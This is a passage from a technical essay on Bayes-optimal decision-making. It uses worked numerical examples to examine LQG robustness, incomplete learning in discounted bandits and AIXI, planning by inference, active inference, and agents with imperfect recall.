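dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

The design assumes m = 1. The cost rate is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², the disturbance w has intensity σ, and the sensor noise has intensity 1. Doyle shows that the system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

With q = σ = 1, the upper limit is about 1.06. The calculations in *doyle counterexample* put the lower limit at 0.92, so an actuator 10% weaker or stronger than expected makes the system unstable. With q = σ = 10,000, an error of 0.01% is enough to make it unstable. Raising q and σ was a common trick for making controllers less sensitive to errors, but here it makes them more sensitive.

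This is consistent with the results of Mania and colleagues, who point out that the error a controller can tolerate depends on the system. Over a finite horizon, such a controller is also admissible in a class of environments that includes m = 1.1, however large its cost is there, because it is the only optimal policy for a prior that assigns probability 1 to m = 1.

If a designer who is unsure of m uses a prior over a range of values, the inputs will have a dual effect, because m multiplies the input just as b did in the unknown-gain example. The two-part design would then no longer be optimal. Doyle suggests keeping the two parts but designing the filter for fictitious noise. This makes the filter less accurate if the model is right, but the controller may tolerate larger errors in the model. Doyle adds that engineers have to test the margins of each LQG design individually.

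## Does a Bayes-optimal policy learn enough to act well?

A dual controller accepts a greater immediate loss to gain information only if it expects the information to reduce later losses by more. That expectation comes from its prior, and discounting gives later reductions less weight. A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore stop learning permanently while it is still wrong.

### Giving up on the better option

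Suppose an agent faces a bandit problem with two options, or *arms*. The safe arm pays 0.5 in every round. The other arm pays 1 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, and its success probability is either 0.8 or 0.3. The agent considers the two values equally likely and uses a discount factor of 0.5, so each round counts half as much as the one before.

The agent tries the unknown arm first, because its expected payoff is 0.55. If the trial fails, Bayes's theorem lowers the probability that the arm is good to

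(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 2/9.

The arm's expected payoff is now 0.411, so trying it again would lower the agent's expected payoff in that round by 0.089. Even if the agent were certain to learn the truth from this second trial, it would have only a 2/9 chance of gaining 0.3 in every later round. The weights of those rounds, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, add up to 1, so the expected gain is 2/9 × 0.3 = 0.067. This is less than the immediate loss, so the agent switches to the safe arm. Playing the safe arm gives it no information about the other one, so its belief stays at 2/9 and it never switches back.

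If the arm is good, the first trial fails with probability 0.2, and the agent gives up. It can also give up later, for instance after a success and two failures, so the total probability of abandoning a good arm is about 0.275. After abandoning a good arm, the agent loses 0.3 in every remaining round.

A more patient agent makes this mistake less often. By the same calculation, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gives up after at most three initial failures, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 after at most five. A good arm fails five times in a row with probability 0.0003, so the mistake is still possible.

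John Gittins discovered that the optimal policy for bandits with independent arms has a simple form. Each arm has an index, and the agent chooses the arm with the highest one. The index is the sure payoff per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payoff and trying the arm. *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) splits the index into the expected immediate payoff and an addition for what the agent can learn. After one failure, these are about 0.411 and 0.035 for the unknown arm. Their sum is below 0.5, so the agent quits.

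### When optimal policies stop learning

Economists first studied this problem for sellers who do not know the demand for their product. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, showed that a seller who chooses optimally between two prices may settle on the worse one forever. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the result to more general bandits with discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) points out that discounting is essential, since the index rule learns completely without it, as F. P. Kelly proved in 1981.

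In a bandit, each trial of the unknown arm gives up at least a fixed amount of expected reward. A seller who can choose any price can give up less by changing the price only slightly. *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run* (McLennan, 1984) showed that the seller can still stop learning.

For example, suppose a customer buys at price x with probability 0.5 − 0.3(x − 1) under one demand curve and 0.5 − 0.7(x − 1) under another. At a price of 1, both probabilities are 0.5, so the seller can't learn which curve is right from whether the customer buys. A seller who considers the curves equally likely also maximizes expected revenue at that price.

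A seller who gives the first curve a probability of 0.7 and maximises only present revenue will charge about 1.10. A sale raises the probability to 0.717, and a refusal lowers it to 0.685. As the probability approaches 0.5, the price approaches 1 and the steps shrink, so the probability never falls below 0.5. In the long run it must go to 1 or to 0.5, the only values in this range at which the seller learns nothing more. The average of a Bayesian's later beliefs equals the present belief, so the seller expects the probability to go to 1 with a chance of 0.4 and to 0.5 with a chance of 0.6.

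If the second curve is the true one, this seller is certain to end up at a price of 1 and never learn which curve is true. Even if the first curve is true, this happens with probability 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The best prices would have been 0.86 and 1.33.

McLennan proved that the optimal policy can have the same defect when the seller also cares about future revenue, if the discount factor is small enough. A small change in price yields little information, which may not be worth even its small cost. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2012) extends the result to any number of possible parameter values. In its model, beliefs can cross the uninformative point, but near that point the agent experiments so little that its beliefs rarely move much further away and often move much closer.

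*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) treats the general problem with discounting. Under broad conditions, the agent's beliefs always converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some problems and incomplete learning in others.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI eventually stops exploring, even though its prior includes every computable environment. Laurent Orseau showed this in 2010, disproving Hutter's conjecture that AIXI's average performance would become optimal in all of these environments.

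AIXI does learn to predict, but Leike and Hutter note that its predictions become accurate only for the actions it takes. Let μ be the true environment and w its prior probability. Given its actions, the agent assigns any sequence of observations at least w times the sequence's probability under μ. The expected total Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the agent's predictions over its whole life is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits. If w is one in a million, this is about 20 bits, so the predictions must eventually become very accurate.

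But this bound covers only the observations the agent receives. Once the bandit agent has switched to the safe arm, it predicts every later payoff perfectly. Yet it still expects 0.411 from an arm that may yield 0.8, and it receives no observation that would correct this estimate.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, show that non-Bayesian agents face the same difficulty. They call a policy *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of a class, its expected future reward approaches the best possible. A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if this holds on average over time, which allows increasingly rare mistakes.

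Suppose there are two actions, "up" and "down". In environment μ, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives nothing. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy loses substantial reward in μ each time it makes a long run of down moves, so after some time T it never makes h down moves in a row, where h depends on the discounting. Environment ν is the same as μ except that a run of h down moves after T unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down move. The policy never unlocks this reward, so its history is the same in both environments. Its value in ν is at most 1/2, whereas moving down at every step after T is worth at least 3/4. Therefore, for any computable way of discounting, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

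Weak asymptotic optimality is possible with geometric discounting, where the weight of a reward falls by a constant factor per step. Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that achieves it, though the policy is not computable. It acts as if the true environment were the first one in a list that fits its history, but at each step n it starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/n. The burst lasts about log n steps, because single random actions would never reach a reward like the one in ν. In the first million steps there are only about 14 bursts, with about 100 random actions in total.

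*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. As the bandit example shows, a Bayes-optimal agent can also stop exploring while still far from certain.

### Where Bayes-optimal policies succeed

In many smaller classes of environments, a Bayes-optimal policy does learn to act well. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) calls a policy *self-optimising* if its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment of a class. It proves that if any policy is self-optimising in a finite or countable class, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy for any prior that gives every environment in the class a positive probability.

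The proof needs only one inequality. Let D(ν) be the shortfall, or regret per step, of the Bayes-optimal policy in environment ν, and let D′(ν) be that of some other policy. No shortfall is negative, and the Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average shortfall under its prior w. For the true environment μ, therefore,

w(μ) D(μ) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) D(ν) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) D′(ν).

If D′ goes to zero in every environment as the horizon grows, the sum on the right goes to zero, and so does D(μ).

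Suppose the same bandit runs for 10,000 rounds with no discounting. A simple policy tries the unknown arm 100 times and then keeps whichever arm looks better. If the arm is bad, the trials lose 100 × 0.2 = 20, or 0.002 per round. If it is good, they lose nothing, and the chance of a wrong choice afterwards is negligible. The simple policy's average shortfall is therefore 0.001 per round. The Bayes-optimal policy's average shortfall is no larger, and each case has probability 0.5, so it loses at most 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 per round in either case. With a discount factor of 0.5, the optimal agent's average long-run loss if the arm is good was 0.275 × 0.3, or about 0.08 per round.

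Hutter shows that finite, fully observed ergodic systems qualify. An agent can explore at random for about m^(2/3) of m steps and then act on the transition probabilities it has estimated, with a shortfall of order m^(−1/3). With discounting, the agent's effective horizon must also grow over time, as happens when the reward at step k has weight 1/k². Under geometric discounting the horizon doesn't grow, so a long exploration phase always uses up a large share of the remaining value.

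A growing horizon doesn't help in every class. Lattimore and Hutter prove that with weights 1/(k(k + 1)), even weak asymptotic optimality is impossible in the class of all computable environments. The agent would have to make exploratory runs about as long as its past, and each would reduce its average reward by a fixed amount.

Some classes of environments have no self-optimising policy because mistakes are permanent. Suppose an operator must open one of two valves and can't tell which one destroys the plant. No policy does well in both possible environments, so Hutter's theorem doesn't apply. Asymptotic optimality is easy to achieve here but worthless. Once the plant is destroyed, no policy can do better than any other, so an agent that opened the wrong valve counts as asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as an unavoidable weakness of asymptotic definitions of optimality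 when mistakes are permanent.

### What exploration costs

An agent can avoid incomplete learning by exploring more than the Bayes-optimal policy for its prior would. In *forced exploration*, the agent occasionally takes random actions. In *posterior sampling*, or Thompson sampling, it draws one environment from the posterior and acts optimally for that environment. In *optimism*, it acts as if each option were as good as the evidence reasonably allows.

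In the bandit with a discount factor of 0.5, after one failure, posterior sampling tries the unknown arm with probability 2/9 in each round. It will therefore try again sooner or later, and if the arm is good, it will eventually find this out. An optimistic agent might treat the arm as good until the probability of this falls below 1%. These policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Expected discounted payoff | Probability of abandoning a good arm for ever |
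|---|---|---|
| Safe arm only | 1.00 | 1 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1.14 | 0.275 |
| Optimistic, with a 1% limit | 1.10 | below 0.01 |
| Posterior sampling | 1.08 | 0 |
| Bayes-optimal for 20 rounds, then posterior sampling | 1.14 | 0 |

Posterior sampling loses about 0.06 of expected payoff, partly because it has only a one-half chance of trying the unknown arm in the first round, when trying it would be better. But the last policy in the table loses less than 0.000001, since the rounds after the twentieth have a combined weight of only about 0.000002.

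Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, prove a general version of this. For any loss, however small, some policy within that loss of the optimum learns every parameter the data can identify. Other policies within the same loss behave very differently in the long run. Discounted Bayes risk is therefore almost no guide to whether a policy will eventually act well. A designer who cares about the distant future should discount less or require convergence separately.

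Bayes-optimality and optimism are related. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) explains that the Gittins index is typically a form of upper confidence bound, the optimistic estimate that many bandit algorithms use. The difference is that the optimal amount to add for learning depends on the discounting. According to *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020), the *knowledge gradient*, which values information by looking only one step ahead, may learn incompletely, while the paper's randomised rule always learns completely.

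An agent can also explore too much. Suppose there are infinitely many arms, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best arm in any sample from the posterior is one the agent has never tried, so posterior sampling never uses the same arm twice and succeeds only half the time. An agent that keeps an arm after a run of successes does much better. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) studies discounted problems in which an agent should learn to perform well but need not find the best arm.

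For the class of all computable environments, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration to AIXI, for example by posterior sampling, because a bad prior such as the dogmatic prior can otherwise keep AIXI from ever acting optimally. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use forced exploration instead. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each action, without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small probability τ it acts at random.

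Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for ε below 1/4, by Lattimore and Hutter's argument. AIQI's random actions occasionally produce the long sequence of actions that unlocks a hidden reward, and AIQI learns from it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows an exploration rate τ of at most 0.001. AIQI must keep exploring at this rate forever, so it never becomes exactly optimal.

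They also show that AIQI becomes nearly Bayes-optimal, but only in its expected reward from late histories onwards, so the result does not limit what AIQI loses while it learns. AIQI is also not self-optimising in some classes where AIXI is, because AIQI may fail to learn the best policy from data that another policy produced.

### When the prior excludes the truth

All these guarantees assume that the agent's model class contains the truth. For AIQI, Kim and Lee require that its predictors include the true distribution of future rewards, which depends in part on AIQI's own behaviour.

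In the bandit, suppose the unknown arm really succeeds 55% of the time, but the agent still allows only 0.8 and 0.3. Each success multiplies the odds on 0.8 by 8/3, and each failure multiplies them by 2/7. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is

0.55 ln(8/3) + 0.45 ln(2/7) ≈ −0.024,

so the odds go to zero if the agent keeps trying. It becomes certain that the success probability is 0.3 and abandons an arm that is better than the safe one. More exploration only makes it reach this conclusion sooner. No single observation reveals the mistake either, because both models give successes and failures positive probability.

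A wrong model can even predict perfectly. Take the system x′ = ax + bu + noise from the discussion of certainty equivalence, where the state is visible and a, b and the cost weights all equal 1. Suppose the agent is certain that b = 2 and has to learn a. Under a control u = −Kx, it can again learn only the combined coefficient a − bK from its data. As data accumulate, the agent settles on K ≈ 0.77 and an estimate of about 1.77 for a. Its model then predicts a coefficient of 1.77 − 2 × 0.77 = 0.23, which matches the true coefficient of 1 − 0.77 = 0.23.

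The agent's average cost is 1.68, exactly as its model predicts. The best control, K = 0.618, would reduce the cost to 1.618, but the model predicts it would raise the cost to 1.94, so the agent has no reason to try it.

Engineers call this problem *closed-loop identifiability*, because the agent's feedback determines which parameters it can estimate separately from its data. One remedy is to switch between two values of K. If K = 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.5 and K = 0.8 gives 0.2, then b = (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1, and so a = 1. Another is to add a random test signal to the input and estimate b from the size of the system's response to it.

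Neither method helps an agent certain that b = 2, since no data can change a probability of 1. But an engineer who adds a test signal can check whether the model's prediction errors are correlated with that signal. If they are, the engineer should widen the prior to include other values of b.

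## Does planning by inference give a Bayes-optimal policy?

A Bayes-optimal agent uses inference to learn about its environment and then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. *Planning by inference* merges the two steps. The agent includes its own actions in a probability model, together with states and observations, and chooses an action from the posterior distribution given some event, such as success at the task. Designers can then plan with existing fast methods for approximate inference. However, the resulting policy does not always minimise expected loss.

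### Conditioning on success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a variable to each step that records whether the step is a "success". In state s, action a succeeds with probability

P(success | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)),

where r is the payoff. Payoffs must be zero or negative to keep this probability from exceeding 1, but a designer can always subtract the highest payoff from all of them. The agent assumes that every step will succeed and computes the posterior probability of each action. If the system has no randomness, the probability of a possible sequence of states and actions is proportional to the exponential of its total payoff, so the best sequence is also the most probable.

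When outcomes are random, planning by inference can favor an action that isn't Bayes-optimal. Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of −1 or an even gamble on 0 or −3, and success has probability exp(payoff). The sure payoff succeeds with probability exp(−1) = 0.37, and the gamble with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × exp(−3) = 0.52. If the two actions start out equally probable, the gamble has a posterior probability of 0.59 given success. But its mean payoff is −1.5, so a Bayes-optimal agent would take the sure payoff.

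The error arises because conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the outcomes as well as those of the actions. Given success, the gamble has a 95% chance of turning out well. As Levine explains, the agent in effect assumes that it has some control over the system's randomness. It values an action at r + ln E[exp V(s′)], where V(s′) is the value of the next state, while the Bellman equation uses r + E[V(s′)]. One very good outcome can therefore outweigh several likely and terrible ones. The agent's choice also depends on the units of payoff, although the Bayes-optimal policy does not. If we divide all payoffs by 10, the probabilities of success become 0.90 for the sure payoff and 0.87 for the gamble, so the agent now favours the sure payoff.

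Levine's remedy is to approximate the posterior with a distribution that keeps the system's true transition probabilities, so that only the policy δ can vary. When the agent minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the posterior, the transition probabilities cancel. The agent then maximises

E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − ln δ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

This is the expected payoff plus the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. The gamble now has its correct value of −1.5, but the agent still takes it 38% of the time because of the entropy term. Dividing the payoffs by a small number α, called the *temperature*, makes the entropy less important. At α = 0.1 the agent takes the gamble less than 1% of the time, and as α goes to zero the policy becomes optimal for the agent's model.

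### Uncertainty about the model

The remedy assumes that the agent knows the system. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, point out that practical versions of the method use estimates of the mean payoffs and ignore how uncertain those estimates are. In their example, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 either always pays 2 or always pays −2, and the agent doesn't know which. All the other actions pay slightly less than 1.

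Suppose there are 100 actions and ten rounds, and the agent considers both values of action 2 equally likely. Trying action 2 once reveals its value. An agent that tries it first earns 20 if the value is 2 and −2 + 9 = 7 if it is −2, an average of 13.5. Always taking action 1 earns 10, so the Bayes-optimal policy starts with action 2.

The inference method uses only action 2's mean payoff, which is 0. It picks this action about once in 270 rounds at a temperature of 1, and about once in two million at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature corrected the choice between the gamble and the sure payoff, but here it removes almost all exploration. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent becomes certainty-equivalent.

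Posterior sampling also chooses actions by inference, but it picks each action with the probability that it is best given the data. It tries action 2 with probability one half in each round until it knows which action is better. Over a long run, its total payoff is on average 2 less than that of an agent that knew the better action from the start, while the Bayes-optimal policy's is 1.5 less. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a small change to the framework Levine describes also gives an algorithm with provably good performance. A designer could instead add the unknown payoff to the hidden state and plan over belief states. At zero temperature, this would give the Bayes-optimal policy, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon.

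### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Another error can occur when an agent learns by imitation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that use a sequence model, such as a language model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones. In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one, and the model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results.

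The model isn't given the prize's location, so it predicts that the expert will open each box with probability one half. Suppose the agent picks a box at random according to this prediction and gets box 1. If it then conditions on "box 1" as though the expert had chosen it, it concludes that the prize must be in box 1, although the correct probability is still one half. If it had picked box 2, it would have been equally certain that the prize was there.

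In general, let θ be the hidden cause, a the action and x its result. Conditioning on the action gives

P(θ | a, x) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(x | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) describes how the expert's knowledge of θ influenced the expert's choice. The agent chose without that knowledge, so its choice is no evidence about θ. Causal models represent such a choice as an *intervention*, written do(a), which sets the action from outside and cuts the link from its usual causes:

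P(θ | do(a), x) ∝ P(θ) P(x | θ, a).

The agent can still learn from the result of its action, but not from having taken it. The belief update for POMDPs already works this way, because the policy's action probabilities cancel.

The error can persist even when results contradict it. Ortega and colleagues simulate a bandit with five arms, one of which succeeds 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an agent that considers all five arms equally likely to be the best tries arm 3 and fails. The correct update lowers the probability that arm 3 is the best from 0.2 to 0.08. An agent that also conditions on its own choice raises it to 0.33. Conditioning on the choice multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, by six, and the failure divides them by three, so each failed try of arm 3 doubles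 those odds.

Arm 1 was the best in the simulations. In one run, an agent that conditioned on its own actions chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it succeeded only five times. In the three runs with interventions, the agents chose arm 1 in 14 of the last 15 rounds. There were only three runs of each kind, so these results are only illustrative, but the calculation above explains them. The difference disappears if the agent can observe everything that guided the expert.

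Treating actions as interventions doesn't make an imitator Bayes-optimal. Its policy is a form of posterior sampling, in which it draws a value of θ and does what the expert would do if θ had that value. In the tiger problem, it would open a door at random without listening, because an expert who knows where the tiger is has no reason to listen.

Ortega and colleagues extend the warning to agents that condition on reaching a goal. Choosing a goal is also an action, so an agent that treats the goal as an observation draws false conclusions about hidden causes. The agent that assumed success made a similar mistake when it raised its estimate of the chance of a good gamble to 95%.

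### Expected free energy

Active inference uses another criterion. The agent has a distribution C that gives high probability to the observations it prefers, and it chooses actions with a low *expected free energy*,

G(a) = −E[ln C(o)] − E[ D(Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a)) ].

Here Q(s | a) is the predicted distribution of the hidden state after action a, Q(s | o, a) is the same distribution updated on observation o, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both averages are over the predicted observations.

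The first term represents the agent's goals. If C(o) is proportional to exp(βr(o)), this term equals −β times the expected payoff, plus a constant. It depends only on a gamble's mean payoff, so it doesn't have the optimism that comes from conditioning on success. The second term rewards the information that the agent expects to gain about the hidden state. The number β sets the weight of payoff relative to information.

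With a small β, the agent can give up payoff for information that it cannot use. Suppose it is making its last decision. It can collect a payoff of 1, or it can collect 0.5 and also learn which of two equally probable states the system is in. The information adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the second option's score. With β = 1, that option scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 and the first scores 1, so the agent chooses the second. It takes the higher payoff only if β is above about 1.4.

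*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) works out when active inference agrees with the Bellman equation. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and payoffs and computes its beliefs about the state exactly, then as β goes to infinity, the standard scheme is optimal for a horizon of one step but not for longer horizons. It scores whole sequences of actions fixed in advance, so it ignores the agent's ability to choose later actions based on what it has seen.

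For example, suppose an agent makes two decisions. At each one, it can bet on "left" or "right", pass, or pay 1 for a hint that reveals the correct side. Both sides are equally likely. A bet wins 10 if it is correct and loses 10 if it is wrong, and it ends the game. Every fixed sequence that starts with the hint has an expected payoff of −1 at best, because a bet chosen in advance wins only half the time. Passing twice is worth 0, so the standard scheme never buys the hint when β is large, even though a policy that buys the hint and follows it earns 9.

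In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) propose a recursive scheme that corrects this. It adds the expected free energy of the present action to that of the best next action, averaged over what the agent might observe and believe by then. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, this scheme is optimal for any finite horizon. They add that the published version generally approximates the agent's beliefs, so its performance depends on how accurate the approximation is.

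Friston and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a game that offers a free hint. They claim that the game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. The payoffs are equal only for sequences fixed in advance. A Bayes-optimal policy takes the hint because it can then place the winning bet, and it needs no separate reward for information.

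### How close is the approximation?

For finite β, Wei compares the standard scheme with the Bayes-optimal policy and with a "naive" agent, which updates its beliefs after every observation but always plans as if no more will come. The standard scheme plans the same way but adds the information term to its payoffs. Wei claims that this term partly makes up for ignoring future observations when planning.

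The evidence is an upper bound on how far each agent falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy. With discount factor γ and a largest payoff of 1, the part of the naive agent's bound that depends on information is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)². The information term lowers this factor by 1/(1 − γ), from 90 to 80 for γ = 0.9 and from 9,900 to 9,800 for γ = 0.99. The relative improvement is therefore small when the agent plans far ahead. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that the actual shortfall is smaller.

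The bounds need strong assumptions too. One is that every action the agents take yields an expected information gain of at least 2 nats. A perfect answer to a question with two equally likely answers yields only 0.69 nats, so the tiger problem cannot meet this condition. A system needs at least eight hidden states to meet it for even one action. Wei acknowledges that the assumptions are conservative, and that in many problems the value of information falls to zero within a few steps, after which the three policies hardly differ.

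In the recursive scheme, the agent already plans for what it will learn, as a dual controller does, so the value of information is part of its expected payoff. Wei notes that without the information term, this scheme would match the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. Adding the term counts the value of information twice and may distract the agent from its task unless β is high enough.

### Information as a goal in itself

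Defenders of active inference reply that maximising payoff is the wrong standard. Friston and colleagues want the agent to seek more information than its task requires, a tendency they connect with curiosity. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open. They regard whether people maximise reward or minimise expected free energy as an empirical question.

Observing that people explore is not enough to answer this question, because Bayes-optimal agents explore too, and Da Costa and colleagues accept that exploring often increases reward in the long run. A better test is whether people give up a payoff for information that they know they can't use. Even then, they may enjoy knowing it, and an ordinary loss function can include that enjoyment.

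A designer who wants an agent to gather information can also change the loss to reward it. The designer can require the agent to finish by reporting a probability distribution q over the environments, and add −ln q(θ) to its loss. The agent's best report is its posterior, and observations reduce the expected loss from the report by the expected information gain. The complete class theorem then applies to the enlarged problem, under its usual conditions. The agent that gave up 0.5 to learn the state would be Bayes-optimal for this new loss, but it still isn't for the original one.

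### Finding a prior afterwards

Wei suggests that one reading of the complete class theorem might have led us to expect the link between active inference and Bayes-optimal policies. That reading is the overly broad one discussed earlier, which holds that for any behaviour and any payoff function, some prior makes the behaviour optimal. It fails in the example with one decision left, where the agent receives 0.5 instead of 1 in both states, so no prior makes its choice optimal for the original payoff.

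A policy can be Bayes-optimal for some prior but not for the one the method used. Suppose the gamble on 0 or −3 depends on an unknown state instead of a coin. Neither option then dominates the other, and the gamble is Bayes-optimal for any prior that gives the good state a probability of at least 2/3. The agent that conditions on success prefers the gamble even with a prior of 1/2, under which the gamble's expected payoff is 0.5 lower than the sure payoff.

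Similarly, always choosing arm 3 of the five-armed bandit is Bayes-optimal for an agent certain that arm 3 is the best. But the agent that misread its own actions initially gave arm 3 a 1/5 probability of being the best, and under that prior the policy has an expected success rate of 35%. Testing whether a planning method is Bayes-optimal for the prior its designer chose requires comparing its actions with the solution of the Bellman equation for that prior.

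## For which kinds of policy does the theorem fail?

The proof that every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal relies on two properties of the problem. The risk set must be convex, so that a hyperplane can separate it from the points that would dominate the policy. The environment must also not depend on the policy, so that an agent that chooses between two policies by coin toss gets the average of their risks. Both properties hold for a single agent that remembers its history and acts on a system that responds only to its actions, but at least one fails for many controllers.

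### An agent that cannot remember a coin toss

Suppose an agent acts twice, choosing a or b each time, and cannot tell the two occasions apart. Environment 1 pays 1 if both actions are a, environment 2 pays 1 if both are b, and all other combinations pay nothing. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of choosing a on each occasion. Its expected payoffs in the two environments are

(p², (1 − p)²).

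Raising p increases the payoff in environment 1 and reduces the payoff in environment 2, so every p is admissible among these policies. But if environment 1 has prior probability w, the average payoff is

wp² + (1 − w)(1 − p)².

This is a U-shaped function of p, so it is largest at p = 0 or p = 1. At p = 1/2 it equals 1/4 for every prior, while the better of the two constant policies gets at least 1/2. The policy p = 1/2 is therefore admissible but not Bayes-optimal for any prior. The Bayes-optimal policies do not form a complete class, because neither constant policy dominates p = 1/2.

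The possible payoffs lie on a curve from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bends towards the origin. An agent that tosses a fair coin once, remembers the result and takes the same action both times gets (1/2, 1/2), which dominates (1/4, 1/4). By varying the coin's bias, the agent can reach every point on the straight line between the two ends, and the theorem holds again. By Kuhn's theorem, an agent with full memory can do the same without a separate coin, by choosing its first action at random and then repeating it.

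Forgetting also makes priors less useful for bounding the best worst-case payoff. In a finite problem with full memory, some prior always gives an exact bound. Among the forgetful policies here, p = 1/2 has the best worst-case payoff, 1/4. But under every prior, some forgetful policy has an average payoff of at least 1/2, so we can't use a prior to prove that 1/4 is the best possible.

A policy that is Bayes-optimal for a prior without zeros is still admissible, because the proof of this part of the finite result only compares averages and does not use convexity.

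### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must leave a motorway at the second exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, and driving past both exits is worth 1. At an exit, the driver cannot tell which one it is or remember whether they have already passed one.

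A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit gets

p² + 4p(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a coin once before the trip, to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", never gives more than 1.

There is only one environment here, so the complete class theorem holds trivially. But the rule that an agent with a prior gains nothing by randomising does not hold. Piccione and Rubinstein prove John Isbell's 1957 result that randomising at each decision can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent may face two decisions on the same path that it cannot tell apart.

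The driver's beliefs depend on the driver's policy. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so when the driver arrives at an exit, the probability that it is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. In an ordinary POMDP, the policy's probabilities cancel out of the belief update.

If the driver uses this belief to choose a new p for the rest of the trip, the best value is 1/3 instead of 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein call this conflict between the plan and the later choice a paradox. *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) replies that the considerations at the two stages differ but that there is no inconsistency. One way to remove the conflict is to hold the policy at the other exit fixed at 2/3. Continuing at the present exit is then worth

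0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6,

and exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The driver has no reason to change the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also find that the optimal plan is consistent if the driver at each exit counts as a separate decision maker.

### Policies with limited memory or a fixed form

A *memoryless* policy for a POMDP chooses each action from the latest observation alone. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed in 1994 that such a policy can do far better if it randomises. Suppose a machine has two states that give the same observation. Action a is right in state 1, and action b is right in state 2. A right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the machine to the other state, while a wrong action gives a reward of −1 and leaves the machine where it is. A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same action, so it is right at most once and gets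 −1 at every other step. A policy that chooses between the actions with equal probability gets an average reward of 0 per step. An agent that remembers its last action and alternates is wrong at most once.

More memory can also restore convexity. Suppose each policy can use m memory states. To mix two such policies, the agent must remember which one it chose, which takes up to 2m states. With k environments, every undominated mixture has the same risks as some mixture of at most k policies, so km states are enough. The forgetful agent has m = 1 and k = 2, so it needs only two memory states, one for each result of the coin toss.

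Engineers also restrict policies by fixing a formula and tuning only its parameters. Every admissible policy in such a family is still Bayes-optimal if the range of parameters is convex and the risk in each environment is a convex function of them. The average of two parameter settings then does at least as well in every environment as a coin toss between them, so the separation argument still works. Suppose a controller with gain K must bring a temperature deviation of 1 to zero in one step, and the next deviation is 1 − bK, where b is 1 or 2. The squared error is convex in K, and the admissible gains are those from 1/2 to 1, each of which is Bayes-optimal for some prior. The forgetful agent's losses, −p² and −(1 − p)², are concave in p instead. For a neural network, the risk is not guaranteed in general to be convex in the weights.

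### A local version of the theorem

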